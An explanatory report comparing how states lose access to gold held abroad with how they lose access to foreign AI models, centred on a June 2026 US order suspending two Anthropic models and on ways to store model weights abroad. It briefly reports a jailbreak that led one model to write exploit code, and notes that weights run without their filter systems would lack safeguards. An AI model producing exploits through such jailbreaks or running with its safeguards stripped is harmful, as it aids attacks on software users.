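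Selling the gold for foreign currency was harder. A freeze works through the custodian, but a government can also forbid its own banks and traders to buy the gold. London and New York, where central banks would normally sell, are in countries that sanctioned Russia. Setser points out that sanctions limited Russia's ability to turn gold into any G7 currency, so Russia needed a country willing to take gold for goods or swap it for something like yuan. In late 2025 he wrote that the gold was still sitting unused in Moscow.

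Russia's central bank began selling gold in December 2025 and had sold about 62 tonnes by the end of September 2026, leaving 2,264 tonnes. It was the world's largest central-bank seller, according to Salimov (2026) in *Russia sells off more gold as war strains government budget*. Analysts quoted in Kitco News' *Russia's central bank sold 44 tonnes of gold in the first half* (2026) think most of the gold went to Russian banks and that the sales were mainly meant to cover the government's budget deficit.

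Russian banks pay for the gold in roubles, which the central bank can create anyway, so sales of this kind do not prove that Russia could use its gold to pay for imports. The sales help the government spend without creating as much new money, but they bring in foreign currency only if someone then sells the gold abroad. The analyst Natalia Milchakova thinks some of it was exchanged for yuan, and Salimov describes China as a major destination for Russian gold.

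The trade figures are of limited help in tracing the central bank's sales. Chinese imports of Russian precious-metal ores and concentrates, including gold and silver, rose by 80% to $1 billion in the first half of 2025, partly because prices were higher. The central bank had not yet begun its sales, so this metal probably came from mines.

At the September price, 62 tonnes were worth about $8 billion, less than 3% of the gold reserve. Russia may have sold so little because it wanted to keep the rest while the price was rising, or because it could not easily sell more. The record so far shows that a sanctioned state can sell small amounts of gold, mainly at home and probably also to China. It is still unknown whether Russia could sell several hundred tonnes quickly, and how large a discount buyers would want.

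France and Russia both keep their gold at home, but only France could ship its bars to London and sell them there. A state that expects sanctions has to consider which governments will let their citizens buy its gold, as well as where the gold is stored.

### Turkey's withdrawal in 2018

Turkey brought its gold home from the United States and Britain in 2018, when its relations with Washington were tense and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was criticising the dollar's global role, according to the extracts from Weiss in Hoffman (2026).

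This is only circumstantial evidence that Turkey feared sanctions, but Turkey also cut its dollar holdings and took gold out of both the United States and Britain, which suggests the same fear. If it had feared only the United States, it could have left its gold in London, so it may have expected Britain to follow an American freeze.

No freeze has followed, so it is impossible to say whether Turkey needed the precaution, but its gold was home before any government ordered the custodians to stop. Banisadr announced Iran's withdrawal in advance, in the middle of a hostage crisis, and Carter froze the reserves before Iran could withdraw them.

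### Lawful pressure or a breach of trust

Supporters of the Russian freeze see it as a lawful response to a war of aggression. According to Caprile and colleagues, their main argument is that the freeze is a countermeasure meant to make Russia stop the war or pay compensation. The frozen money gives Russia a reason to negotiate, and governments can return it if Russia complies.

Critics reply that central banks keep reserves abroad on the understanding that they can have them back. They also doubt that countries other than Ukraine are entitled to use countermeasures. Even those who accept a freeze may object to confiscation, because countermeasures should be temporary and reversible. The EU made its freeze indefinite in December 2025. It can still reverse the freeze, but nearly five years after the freeze began, it is no longer obviously temporary.

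Critics could make a stronger case about Iran. The United States could have justified the freeze by citing the hostage-taking, which was a grave breach of international law, but Miller said that Carter had acted because Iran wanted to withdraw its deposits. If asking for the money back can cause a freeze, every depositor on poor terms with its custodian's government has a reason to withdraw early and quietly.

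There is less evidence that the Russian freeze has frightened other depositors. The European Central Bank warned that weaker protection of foreign assets could discourage central banks from holding euros, and Urbain said in November 2026 that international investors had begun to doubt the rule of law in the EU. She has an interest in saying so, since a confiscation could ruin her company. The euro's share of global reserves has stayed at about 20%, and Setser finds that it has risen slightly since the freeze.

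These figures do not show that trust is intact. Setser explains that China has few alternatives to Western currencies for reserves as large as its own, and that most other big holders are Western states or their partners, which don't expect their reserves to be frozen. A central bank can also move its euros to another custodian without changing the currency shares. Gold is easier to take home than euros, so surveys of where central banks have stored it since 2022 may be better evidence of how much they trust custodians.

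## What the gold cases share and where they differ

Most depositors in these cases received their gold when they asked for it. Custodians refused when their own government was in conflict with the depositor's, or when people disagreed about who the depositor's government was.

| Case | Feared event | Layout | Method and time | What the custodians did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic states, 1940 | War; Estonia also feared a lack of credit | Gold in four countries and at the BIS | Little moved before the occupation | Sweden obeyed Moscow, the others did not | No access for about 50 years, then most of it returned or replaced |
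| Iran, 1979 | Unclear | New York Fed and American banks, partly abroad | Announced a withdrawal, had no time to make it | Froze everything | Settlement in 1981, last large sum in 1987 |
| Venezuela, 2011–2012 | Western financial turmoil, perhaps seizure | Most gold at home, about 50 t abroad | 160 t flown home in about two months | Released it | Government later spent most of it |
| Germany, 2013–2017 | Public doubts about gold abroad | Half at home, half in New York and London | 674 t shipped in under five years | Released it | Finished early |
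| Netherlands, 2014 | Too much gold in one place | Equal shares at home and in New York | 122.5 t shipped | Released it | Finished |
| Turkey, 2018 | Probably American sanctions | Gold brought home from the US and Britain | Within 2018 | Released it | No freeze followed |
| Venezuela, since 2018 | Sanctions | 31 t in London | Asked after relations had soured | Refused | Gold still in London in late October 2026 |
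| Russia, 2022 | American sanctions | Gold at home, currency in many countries | Left American custodians in 2019 | Western governments froze jointly | About $300 billion blocked, gold hard to sell abroad |
| France, 2025–2026 | None admitted | Everything at home | 129 t sold and bought back in seven months | Carried out the sales | Finished |
| Netherlands, 2026 | A severe crisis | More in London, less in New York | 86 t sold or shipped in six months | Carried out the orders | Finished |

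### Recognition mattered more than friendship

Good relations explain the releases to Germany, the Netherlands and France, and probably to Austria, which Ma reports brought 90 tonnes home from London between 2015 and 2018. But Chávez got Venezuela's gold back while denouncing the dollar, and Turkey got its gold back during a quarrel with Washington. In all these cases, the custodians' governments recognised the depositor's government and had not frozen its assets.

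A depositor can't count on a formal break between governments to warn it before it loses access to its gold. The Bank of England first refused to release gold to Maduro's central bank before Britain had recognised a rival president, and the United States froze Iran's assets only ten days after the seizure of the American embassy.

A friendly custodian may be unable to keep its promise to protect the gold, as Belgium found when Vichy France handed Belgian gold to Germany. A custodian's refusal to hand over gold can also serve the owner, as it did when Britain and the United States kept the Baltic states' gold from Moscow.

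### Moving early was not enough

Every successful withdrawal took place before the custodian's government acted against the depositor. This is almost true by definition, because a freeze stops withdrawals. The early moves that went wrong are more instructive. Russia moved its dollars out of American custody more than two years before it invaded Ukraine, but it left much of its reserve with a Belgian depository, and Belgium joined the freeze. Venezuela brought 160 tonnes of gold home in time, but its own government then spent most of it.

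Nobody has yet tried to freeze German, Dutch, French or Turkish gold. These cases show that a depositor can withdraw gold cheaply when there is no dispute, but not that the withdrawals prevented a loss.

### Counting governments instead of vaults

Spreading reserves helped Lithuania in 1940, when the custodians' governments responded differently to Moscow, but did little for Russia in 2022, when Western governments acted together. Holding deposits in several cities did not help Iran either, because the US government alone could block deposits in American banks' branches abroad.

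Separate decisions have a drawback too. A state that divides its gold equally among five governments, each with an independent 10% chance of freezing it, is very unlikely to lose access to all of it. But it has a 41% chance of losing access to at least some, compared with 10% if one such government held everything. The average loss is 10% of the gold either way. Spreading is usually worthwhile for a gold reserve, because a state can manage more easily without a fifth of its gold than without all of it.

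### Easy to sell or safe from seizure

Krishan Gopaul, an analyst at the World Gold Council, described central banks as weighing "custody risk, physical accessibility and market liquidity", according to Ma. France and the Netherlands weighed these factors differently in the same year, and France chose Paris while the Netherlands chose London.

Gold stored at home is safer from seizure but harder to trade, though this tradeoff is easy to exaggerate. Turkey, which brought gold home in 2018, sold 85 tonnes in the first seven months of 2026, and Russia sold 50, according to Kitco News' *Central banks add 23 net tonnes of gold in July* (2026). Domestic storage evidently doesn't prevent large sales, though these totals don't show who bought the gold or where the bars were.

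### Weiss on gold and the dollar

In a November 2026 note, Weiss tested whether central banks that take gold out of the United States also move away from the dollar. He found that the three European countries mostly do not. The figures come from Hoffman's and EconoTimes' reports on the note.

| Country | Share of its US-held gold moved | Dollar share of its foreign currency reserves |
|---|---|---|
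| Germany, 2013–2017 | one fifth | around 90% throughout, over 80% in March 2026 |
| Netherlands, 2014 | two fifths | 83%, little changed |
| Netherlands, 2026 | two fifths | down 10 percentage points, still more than half |
| France, 2025–2026 | all | steady at 60% |

Russia and Turkey, by contrast, cut their dollar shares sharply. Weiss concludes that the economic benefits of dollars seem to outweigh the possible costs for the three euro area banks.

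This is decent evidence that none of the three expected an American freeze soon. The Dutch figures also suggest that a central bank can decide where to keep its gold separately from how much to hold in dollars. The dollar share hardly changed when DNB moved gold in 2014, then fell to nearly 50% in 2018, when DNB moved none, and later recovered.

But the shares are weaker evidence of motive than they seem, partly because foreign currency is now a small part of these reserves. Gold makes up more than 80% of Germany's reserves at the market price, according to an earlier note by Weiss that Hoffman also describes. Since 37% of that gold is in New York, the bars there are worth at least about 30% of Germany's total reserves, while its dollars can hardly be more than a sixth. If the Bundesbank feared Washington, it would have good reason to worry about the gold before the dollars.

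KSE Institute (2025), a Ukrainian research institute that favours confiscating Russia's assets, argues that assets outside the G7 currencies are rarely both plentiful and easy to sell. This is another reason a central bank may keep dollars it doesn't fully trust. Moving gold from New York to Paris or London doesn't require switching to an asset that is scarcer or harder to sell, so a mildly worried central bank might well move its gold and keep its dollars.

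Nor does a currency share show who has custody, as Russia's dollars in Belgium illustrate.

The Dutch decline in 2026 fits Weiss's argument least well, because the dollar share fell while the gold was leaving. He warns that his monthly and annual Dutch figures come from different sources and that the monthly ones consistently show a lower dollar share, so the true decline may be smaller than 10 percentage points.

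Changes in the worldwide dollar share are even harder to interpret. The share fell by 7 percentage points between 2015 and 2021, but Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's research blog, argues that such a fall can occur with almost no change in individual countries' preferences. If countries that keep a small share of their reserves in dollars build up reserves faster than others, the worldwide share falls even if no country changes its policy.

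Commentators have their own interests. Weiss works for the US central bank, though he writes in his own name. *Economic Watch* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, presented the same European moves as a sign of concern about American financial credibility. The central banks did not give fear of seizure as a main reason, but they probably would not have said so if it had been.

A state's motive is easier to infer from its gold and dollar moves together than from either alone. A state that brings its gold home and also sells its dollars, as Russia and Turkey did, very likely fears sanctions. If it moves only its gold, the motive could be public opinion, better bars, easier trading or mild distrust.

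### The World Gold Council's survey

The World Gold Council surveyed 76 central banks about their gold between 5 February and 19 May 2026 (The Nation Thailand, 2026). Eighteen were from advanced economies and 58 from emerging and developing ones (World Gold Council, *Strategic considerations in gold reserves management*, 2026), so the results are limited evidence about countries like Germany or France. Geopolitics mattered to the reserve decisions of 95% of the banks from emerging and developing economies and 67% of those from advanced economies.

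Storage at home has fallen since 2025, while the share of banks that declined to answer has risen. But Ash (2026) points out in *Gold Rush from London?* that 2025 was the unusual year. Between 21% and 29% of banks declined in each of the four years before it. The last column of the table excludes banks that declined to answer. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *Safe from seizure* (Bindseil, Daskalova and Senner, 2026).

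| Year | Stored gold at home | Declined to answer | Stored gold at home, among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35% | 21–29% | 44–49% |
| 2024 | 41% | 21–29% | 52–58% |
| 2025 | 59% | 8% | 64% |
| 2026 | 49% | 20% | 61% |

On this calculation, storage at home became more common after 2023, though by less than in the headline figures, and then levelled off. The Bank of England's apparent loss of popularity disappears, since it stored gold for 70% of the banks that answered in 2025 and 71% in 2026.

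The calculation assumes that banks that did not say where their gold is resemble those that did. This may be wrong, because a central bank that has just moved its gold may be the least willing to disclose its location. Different banks may also have taken part each year.

Answers about recent changes suggest more movement. In the World Gold Council survey, 9% of banks had increased storage at home in the past year, up from 5% in 2025, and 10% had spread their gold among more places abroad, up from 2%. If all 76 banks answered, the latest shares equal about seven and eight banks. For the coming year, 7% planned more storage at home and 9% planned to use more places abroad.

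Ash, whose company stores gold for private investors, adds that 17% of banks reported increasing storage at home in 2018. He also cites a list of ten central banks that moved gold home. Eight did so before 2020, so the 2022 freeze of Russia's reserves can't have caused their moves. Some of the ten, such as Poland, had bought gold in London and flown it home, which is weaker evidence of distrust than withdrawing gold they had long stored abroad.

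### Flows in New York and London

The Federal Reserve publishes the total value of the foreign gold it holds, priced at a fixed $42.22 an ounce, so changes in the figure reflect changes in weight, not in the market price. Converted to tonnes, the total was about 5,933 in July 2025 (*International Summary Statistics*, 2025), 5,804 in January 2026 and 5,759 in June (*International Summary Statistics*, 2026).

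The gold in the vault's foreign accounts fell by 129 tonnes between July and January, exactly the amount France sold. The total would not have changed if another central bank had bought those bars and left them in its own New York account, so the French gold probably left the foreign accounts, unless other depositors' withdrawals happened to add up to the same weight.

Another 45 tonnes left New York between January and June. Goldman Sachs estimated that the gold held there fell by 40 tonnes in August alone, while the gold held at the Bank of England rose by 46 tonnes, according to Pringle (2026), in *Central banks around the world are quietly stockpiling four times more gold*. DNB took about 78 tonnes out of New York between March and August, so it could account for most of the decline.

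Two depositors thus account for nearly all the gold known to have left New York in this period. In June 2026 the vault still held slightly more foreign gold than the 5,738 tonnes it held at the end of 2022. There was no general withdrawal after Russia's reserves were frozen, though newly bought gold may have gone elsewhere. The total also depends heavily on Germany, which owns more than a fifth of it.

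Ash reports that the Bank of England's holdings of gold for other central banks had also grown, reaching a four-year high by mid-2026.

### Refusals nobody hears about

Outsiders know where only some of the world's official gold is. The Bank of England's *Gold statistics* give the total weight of gold in its vaults each month but don't name depositors. Weiss (2025), in *De-Dollarization?*, calls country-level data on storage "sparse" and finds other gaps in the data. Of 62 countries that owned more gold at the end of 2023 than at the end of 2008, fewer than 30 disclosed the currency shares of their reserves while they were buying. Estimates of total official purchases after 2021 are more than twice what governments reported.

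Public freezes are easier to count. *Seizing central bank assets?* (Ferrari Minesso, Krahnke and colleagues, 2025) presents a database of 117 freezes and seizures of central bank assets from 1914 to 2024, about one a year. Bindseil and colleagues report that Russia's frozen assets were more than three times as large, relative to global reserves, as those in the median case. The database also records which country or coalition imposed each measure, so it is a better guide to joint refusals than the few cases in the table above.

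Even so, estimating the probability of a freeze from the 117 cases would require knowing how many deposits existed and how many of their owners had quarrelled with the custodian's government. The researchers also relied on newspapers, journals and scholarly accounts, as Ferrari Minesso explains in a set of slides, so they would have missed any refusal that both sides kept secret.

Custodians and depositors both have reasons to keep refusals secret. A custodian that refuses an order may frighten its other depositors, and a central bank that admits to a refusal tells the markets that it can't use part of its reserves. Some depositors may never ask because they expect a refusal or fear that asking will provoke a freeze, as Iran's announcement did.

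Successful withdrawals can also stay secret, as the Bundesbank's withdrawal from London did until 2012. But a central bank that has recovered its gold can announce it whenever that becomes useful, while one that was refused gains little by saying so. The known cases therefore probably make custodians look more willing to release gold than they are, particularly to depositors on poor terms with the custodian's government.

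## Digital assets: the 2026 cut-off of two AI models, and copies kept abroad

The American company Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreigners from using them, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. A central bank that can't get its gold back may not disclose it, but this cut-off was public within hours.

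Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. Before the order, Anthropic had let organisations in more than 15 countries use Mythos, including some that work in healthcare, power and water supply, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

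### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The order came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Axios' *Scoop* reports that it required a licence to export the two models, to pass them on abroad or to transfer them to foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

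The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. An official told Axios that another company had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

The other company was Amazon. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

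Anthropic replied that these were minor flaws that other models could also find. After later tests, it reported that several less capable models, including one from a Chinese developer, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit. The company also objected to the procedure. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done under a law with clear and transparent rules. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, hardly any developer could release a new one.

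Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but others could check its technical claim. It reports that the Commerce Department's own testing centre for AI found the safeguards extremely strong. The government's reason also does not fit the order well, because a jailbreak works as well for an American as for a foreigner. American police can reach American criminals more easily, but that hardly explains why hospitals and water companies in allied countries had to lose access to the model.

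ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reported that cybersecurity executives asked the administration to lift the order, saying it could help America's adversaries. The British government spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption. A source close to Donald Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance", according to Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the European Union secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later.

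On 15 June, at the opening dinner of the G7 summit in France, representatives of several countries talked to Lutnick about a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. Two days later, at a lunch with the leaders, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance on AI rules. Nothing binding came of it, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the leaders and the companies did not discuss the order itself at their meeting.

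On 26 June the government let some "trusted partners", all of them American, use Mythos 5, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to search for security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use and help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

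In June 2026 Britain was not in conflict with the United States, and nobody disputed who governed Britain, so neither of the usual reasons for refusing to release gold applied. The US government was worried about the model, not the British, but British users lost access along with everyone else. Good relations with the supplier's government therefore protect a user of AI less than they protect an owner of gold.

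A state may also never get access to a new model. In late June, OpenAI limited its newest models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the US government's request.

### Why remote access is weaker than a deposit

The users who lost access had used the models remotely, and none had the weights. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of such models typically stay on servers in the United States. Venezuela could at least go to court over gold it owned, but a user of Fable 5 had bought a service and owned no part of the model.

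It is unclear whether American export law covers such a service. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. The department has sent such letters fairly often to stop sales of chip technology to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

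Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether using a model remotely counts as an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who sends a prompt never sees the weights, and in 2016 the department said that merely potential access to technology was not a release. The department could reply that a rival can distil a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The essay still finds it a considerable stretch to call remote access a release. The company Legion Legaltech sued on similar grounds on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

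The law is clearer on weights than on remote access. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who called the June order "standardless", describes the weights as the actual item of technology. The US government would therefore have a better legal case against sending a copy abroad than it had for cutting off remote users.

### American and Chinese rules on sending weights abroad

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the main American rule on model weights, to control exports of advanced chips and some weights. As issued, it covered only unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Companies could not send these weights to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the United States or a closely allied country could store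 them, in data centres that met strict security standards, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. A foreign government's archive does not obviously fit those terms.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in May 2026 that the department had not taken the formal steps needed to repeal it. The rule is therefore still legally in effect, according to the law firm Pillsbury, although the Harvard Law Review essay treats it as gone. Pillsbury also notes that the government has five years to act against violations. A company that sends closed weights abroad without a licence is relying on a policy that this administration or the next could reverse.

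The same rule also covers the weights of certain models trained outside the United States on advanced chips made with American technology or equipment, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. So even if a group of states trained its own model at home, American law could restrict where it sent copies.

China proposed controls of its own on 16 October 2026. The draft adds 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export is banned or needs permission. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that China could restrict the local deployment of a language model abroad if it involves a listed technology. A Chinese company that runs the model on its own cloud abroad could qualify for easier treatment, such as an automatic licence. Access over the internet would need no permission. The consultation ran until 15 November,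 but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared.

| Use of a model abroad | US order of June 2026 (lifted) | US weights rule of 2025 (in effect, not enforced) | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign users send requests over the internet | licence needed | not covered | not covered |
| The developer runs a copy on its own servers abroad | licence needed | exception for some companies | easier licensing possible |
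| A foreign holder receives a copy | licence needed | licence often needed | can be restricted |
| Anyone uses published weights | not affected | exempt | exempt |

China's draft controls would affect ordinary users less than the American order does, but they would restrict the transfer a state needs to get its own copy of a model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports the commerce ministry as saying that most AI technology will remain free to export, and that the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as software that writes malicious code by itself.

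Published weights are the exception in both countries, because no government can recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it. So a state can already keep a copy of any published model without asking the developer's government, but it can't be sure that the next model will be published. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed with large technology companies whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

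### Whether a copy abroad would have helped in June

A foreign copy of Fable 5 would have had to leave the United States very early. The public had the model for only three days before the order, and the government had already asked Anthropic to delay the release, so it is unlikely to have welcomed an export of the weights. Copies of Anthropic's earlier models would have made little difference because those models were still online, but such copies would matter in a wider cut-off.

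Suppose that a copy had reached London in time. Its usefulness would have depended mostly on who held it.

If Anthropic or an American cloud company had kept the copy on its own servers in London, the order would have stopped foreigners from using it there too. The American freeze of Iran's money in 1979 likewise covered the London branches of American banks.

A British company's position would have been less certain. The letter went to Anthropic, so the department would probably have had to send the British company a separate one. It could have done so, because American export law still covers American technology after it leaves the country. A transfer from Britain to France, for example, would count as a re-export. A company with American customers or suppliers would probably have obeyed.

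A British government agency would have been the hardest holder to stop, because export law deals mainly with transfers and the agency would already have had the weights. But the copy would probably have come with conditions, since the United States could have required a promise to stop using the model on request before consenting to the export. If the agency broke that promise, it could have kept using Fable 5 but might not have received the next model.

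Before 12 June, the only American licence requirement for such a transfer came from the unenforced 2025 rule, and it applied only if Anthropic had used more computing power than the rule's threshold. Anthropic may therefore have been able, in practice, to make the transfer lawfully if it had been willing. From 12 June, any transfer would have needed an individual licence. A source close to Trump gave Britain's request for an exemption "zero chance", which suggests that Washington would have refused an application.

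Giving anyone the weights would also have created a security risk. Several of Fable 5's safeguards are smaller, separate AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Anthropic could improve these filters during the shutdown because it controlled the servers. A foreign holder, or a thief who stole its copy, could run the weights without the filters and would then have something close to Mythos 5, the version that Anthropic trusted only selected organisations to use. Gold custodians never had to consider this risk, because gold bars are no more dangerous in one vault than in another.

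The reported talks at the G7 were about access, which the United States could withdraw again. The allies do not seem to have asked for weights. RUSI expects the episode to strengthen two other responses: developing models at home and relying more on published ones. It cites a British industry group's newly announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model and a package of European Commission technology proposals. Neither response would have restored access to Fable 5 in June, but both would reduce the harm from a later cut-off.

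### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia already keeps a digital copy abroad under a treaty. Its position is closer to a gold depositor's, because it owns what it stores.

Estonia runs much of its government online and suffered large cyberattacks in 2007. On 20 June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg on hosting data and information systems. The result, known as a data embassy, is a set of servers under Estonian control in a data centre in Betzdorf that belongs to the Luxembourg state.

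The treaty makes the premises inviolable. Luxembourg's authorities may not search them or seize what is in them, and may enter only with the consent of Estonia's representative. Embassies have similar protection under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961. But that convention deals with diplomatic missions and does not mention server rooms, so the two governments wrote a separate agreement.

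Estonia keeps backup copies of the ten databases it considers most critical on servers in Luxembourg. They include the population, land, business and pension registers, the treasury's information system, court files and the State Gazette, which contains the official text of Estonian laws. The government normally works from servers at home. If it lost its data centres, or its territory, it could restore the databases from the copies and run essential services from Luxembourg.

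Estonia alone decides who can open the copy, and Estonian law governs the data. The copy is better protected than gold held abroad usually is. A contract between two central banks does not bind the custodian's government, as Venezuela found in London, but Luxembourg's government has itself promised not to interfere with the servers. The servers are also protected from seizure whether the order comes from a court or a minister, while lawyers still dispute whether the same is true of central bank reserves.

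But the treaty binds only Luxembourg and Estonia, so it could not prevent a third country from attacking the network connections or forbidding its companies to maintain the equipment. A dispute over who governed Estonia could also cause trouble, because Luxembourg would have to decide whose representative to admit. Estonia would be less exposed to that problem than Venezuela was, because officials who still had the passwords and keys could use the servers remotely without asking a custodian to hand anything over, though an occupier who captured the keys could do the same.

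Estonia has not yet had to govern from its copy in Luxembourg. The best evidence that such a copy can work comes from Ukraine, which moved critical government data and services to data centres across Europe when Russia invaded in 2022. Microsoft, which helped with the move, says it kept Ukraine's digital services running out of range of Russian missiles. However, Ukraine was saving its own data, and the company that hosted it wanted to help.

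An agreement like Estonia's could protect weights from the host country's police and courts. It would not give a state the right to obtain the weights from a foreign developer, nor would it cancel the conditions of an American export licence.

### Microsoft's backup code in Switzerland

Microsoft's European customers have the same problem as users of Fable 5, because they depend on software that an American company owns. In April 2025, soon after Trump announced steep tariffs, Microsoft made several promises to reassure these customers.

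First, Microsoft said it would go to court to "promptly and vigorously" contest any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It offered to write this commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It pointed out that it had sued the Obama administration four times, partly to protect customers' privacy.

Microsoft's second promise was to store backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland, in case a court required it to suspend services anyway. The company would give European partners, chosen in advance, the legal rights they needed to "access and use this code". It was already making such arrangements for Bleu, a French cloud company owned by Capgemini and Orange, and for Delos, a German one owned by SAP.

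A year later, the Microsoft executives Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel reported in *One year on* that the promise to sue had become legally binding in contracts with European governments and the Commission, and that Microsoft had started a partnership with Delos to keep services running in a crisis. They do not mention the Swiss repository. Microsoft may well have set it up, since a company has reasons not to disclose where it keeps its code, but customers can't tell from the report whether the copy exists or how recent it is.

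The partners' rights also seem to begin late. Microsoft promised to contest an order to suspend services, not to disobey it, so services could stop while the case was in court. Under the arrangement Microsoft described in 2025, the partners would need the code if a court required the company to suspend services. But the order that shut down Fable 5 was a letter from a minister that took effect at once, and the episode lasted 19 days. A lawsuit could easily have taken longer. The contracts may define the trigger for the partners' rights more broadly, but Microsoft's announcement does not specify who decides when that trigger has been met, or who holds the keys to the repository.

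The repository is under Swiss law, the partners are under French or German law, and Microsoft is under American law. A US order could forbid Microsoft to open the repository or help anyone use its contents. If the partners already had working access, the order would not keep the code from them, but they would lose Microsoft's updates and the help of its engineers. If they first had to ask Microsoft for access, they would be in the position of a depositor whose custodian has just been ordered to freeze its assets. Swiss neutrality might help, although Switzerland joined the freeze of Russia's reserves in 2022.

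Nobody outside Microsoft has reported a trial in which a partner took the code and ran a service without the company. Such a trial would be more useful than another contract, because a partner may have the right to use millions of lines of unfamiliar code but be unable to run them. The Dutch central bank practised two ways of moving its gold before it needed either, even though gold bars are much easier to take over than software.

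Microsoft's pledge also concerns the code behind its cloud, and the company did not promise to put any AI model's weights in Switzerland. Another Microsoft product comes closer to a local copy, because Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel say it now lets customers run some AI models on their own equipment, even with no outside connection. A supplier can't switch off a disconnected machine, although the customer still depends on the supplier for the next version.

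## Placing copies of AI weights in several countries

When a state divides its gold equally among three custodians, none of them can withhold or lose more than a third of it. Model weights are a file that any holder can copy, and each full copy is the whole asset. A group of states that places full copies with three custodians can keep using the model as long as one of them cooperates, but a thief also needs to steal only one copy. Each added custodian lowers the risk of being cut off and raises the risk of theft.

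These risks fall on different parties. The group loses the model if the custodians refuse access. If a copy leaks, the group still has the model, but the developer loses a trade secret and the public is exposed to whatever the thief does with it. The group will therefore tend to want more copies than the developer or its government will accept.

### Full copies and key shares

The group can reduce this tradeoff by encrypting the weights and dividing the key. In a k-of-n arrangement, each of n custodians holds a share of the key. Any k of them together can unlock the weights, but fewer than k cannot.

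The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, works because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The group picks a line that starts at height 7 and rises by a random amount, say 4, with each step. It tells one custodian the height after one step (11), another the height after two steps (15) and the last the height after three (19). Any two custodians can work out the slope and follow the line back to 7. One custodian alone can't, because a line through a single point can start anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one custodian's number reveals nothing about the key. To require three custodians instead of two, the group uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

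Every custodian can also store the whole encrypted file, since it is useless without the key.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose that each custodian has a 10% chance (p) of refusing access when the group asks for it and a 2% chance (q) of leaking what it holds, and that the custodians behave independently. These percentages are assumptions, because nobody has measured either risk for model weights.

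| Arrangement | Chance that the group is cut off | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | p = 10% | q = 2% |
| Three full copies | p³ = 0.1% | 1 − (1 − q)³ = 5.9% |
| Key shares, any 2 of 3 | 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 2.8% | 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 0.12% |
| Key shares, all 3 needed | 1 − (1 − p)³ = 27.1% | q³ = 0.0008% |

With three full copies, the group loses access only if all three custodians refuse, but a single leak is enough to expose the weights. With 2-of-3 key shares, it takes two refusals to cut the group off and two leaks to expose the key. For any k and n, the formulas are:

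- cut off = Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from n − k + 1 to n
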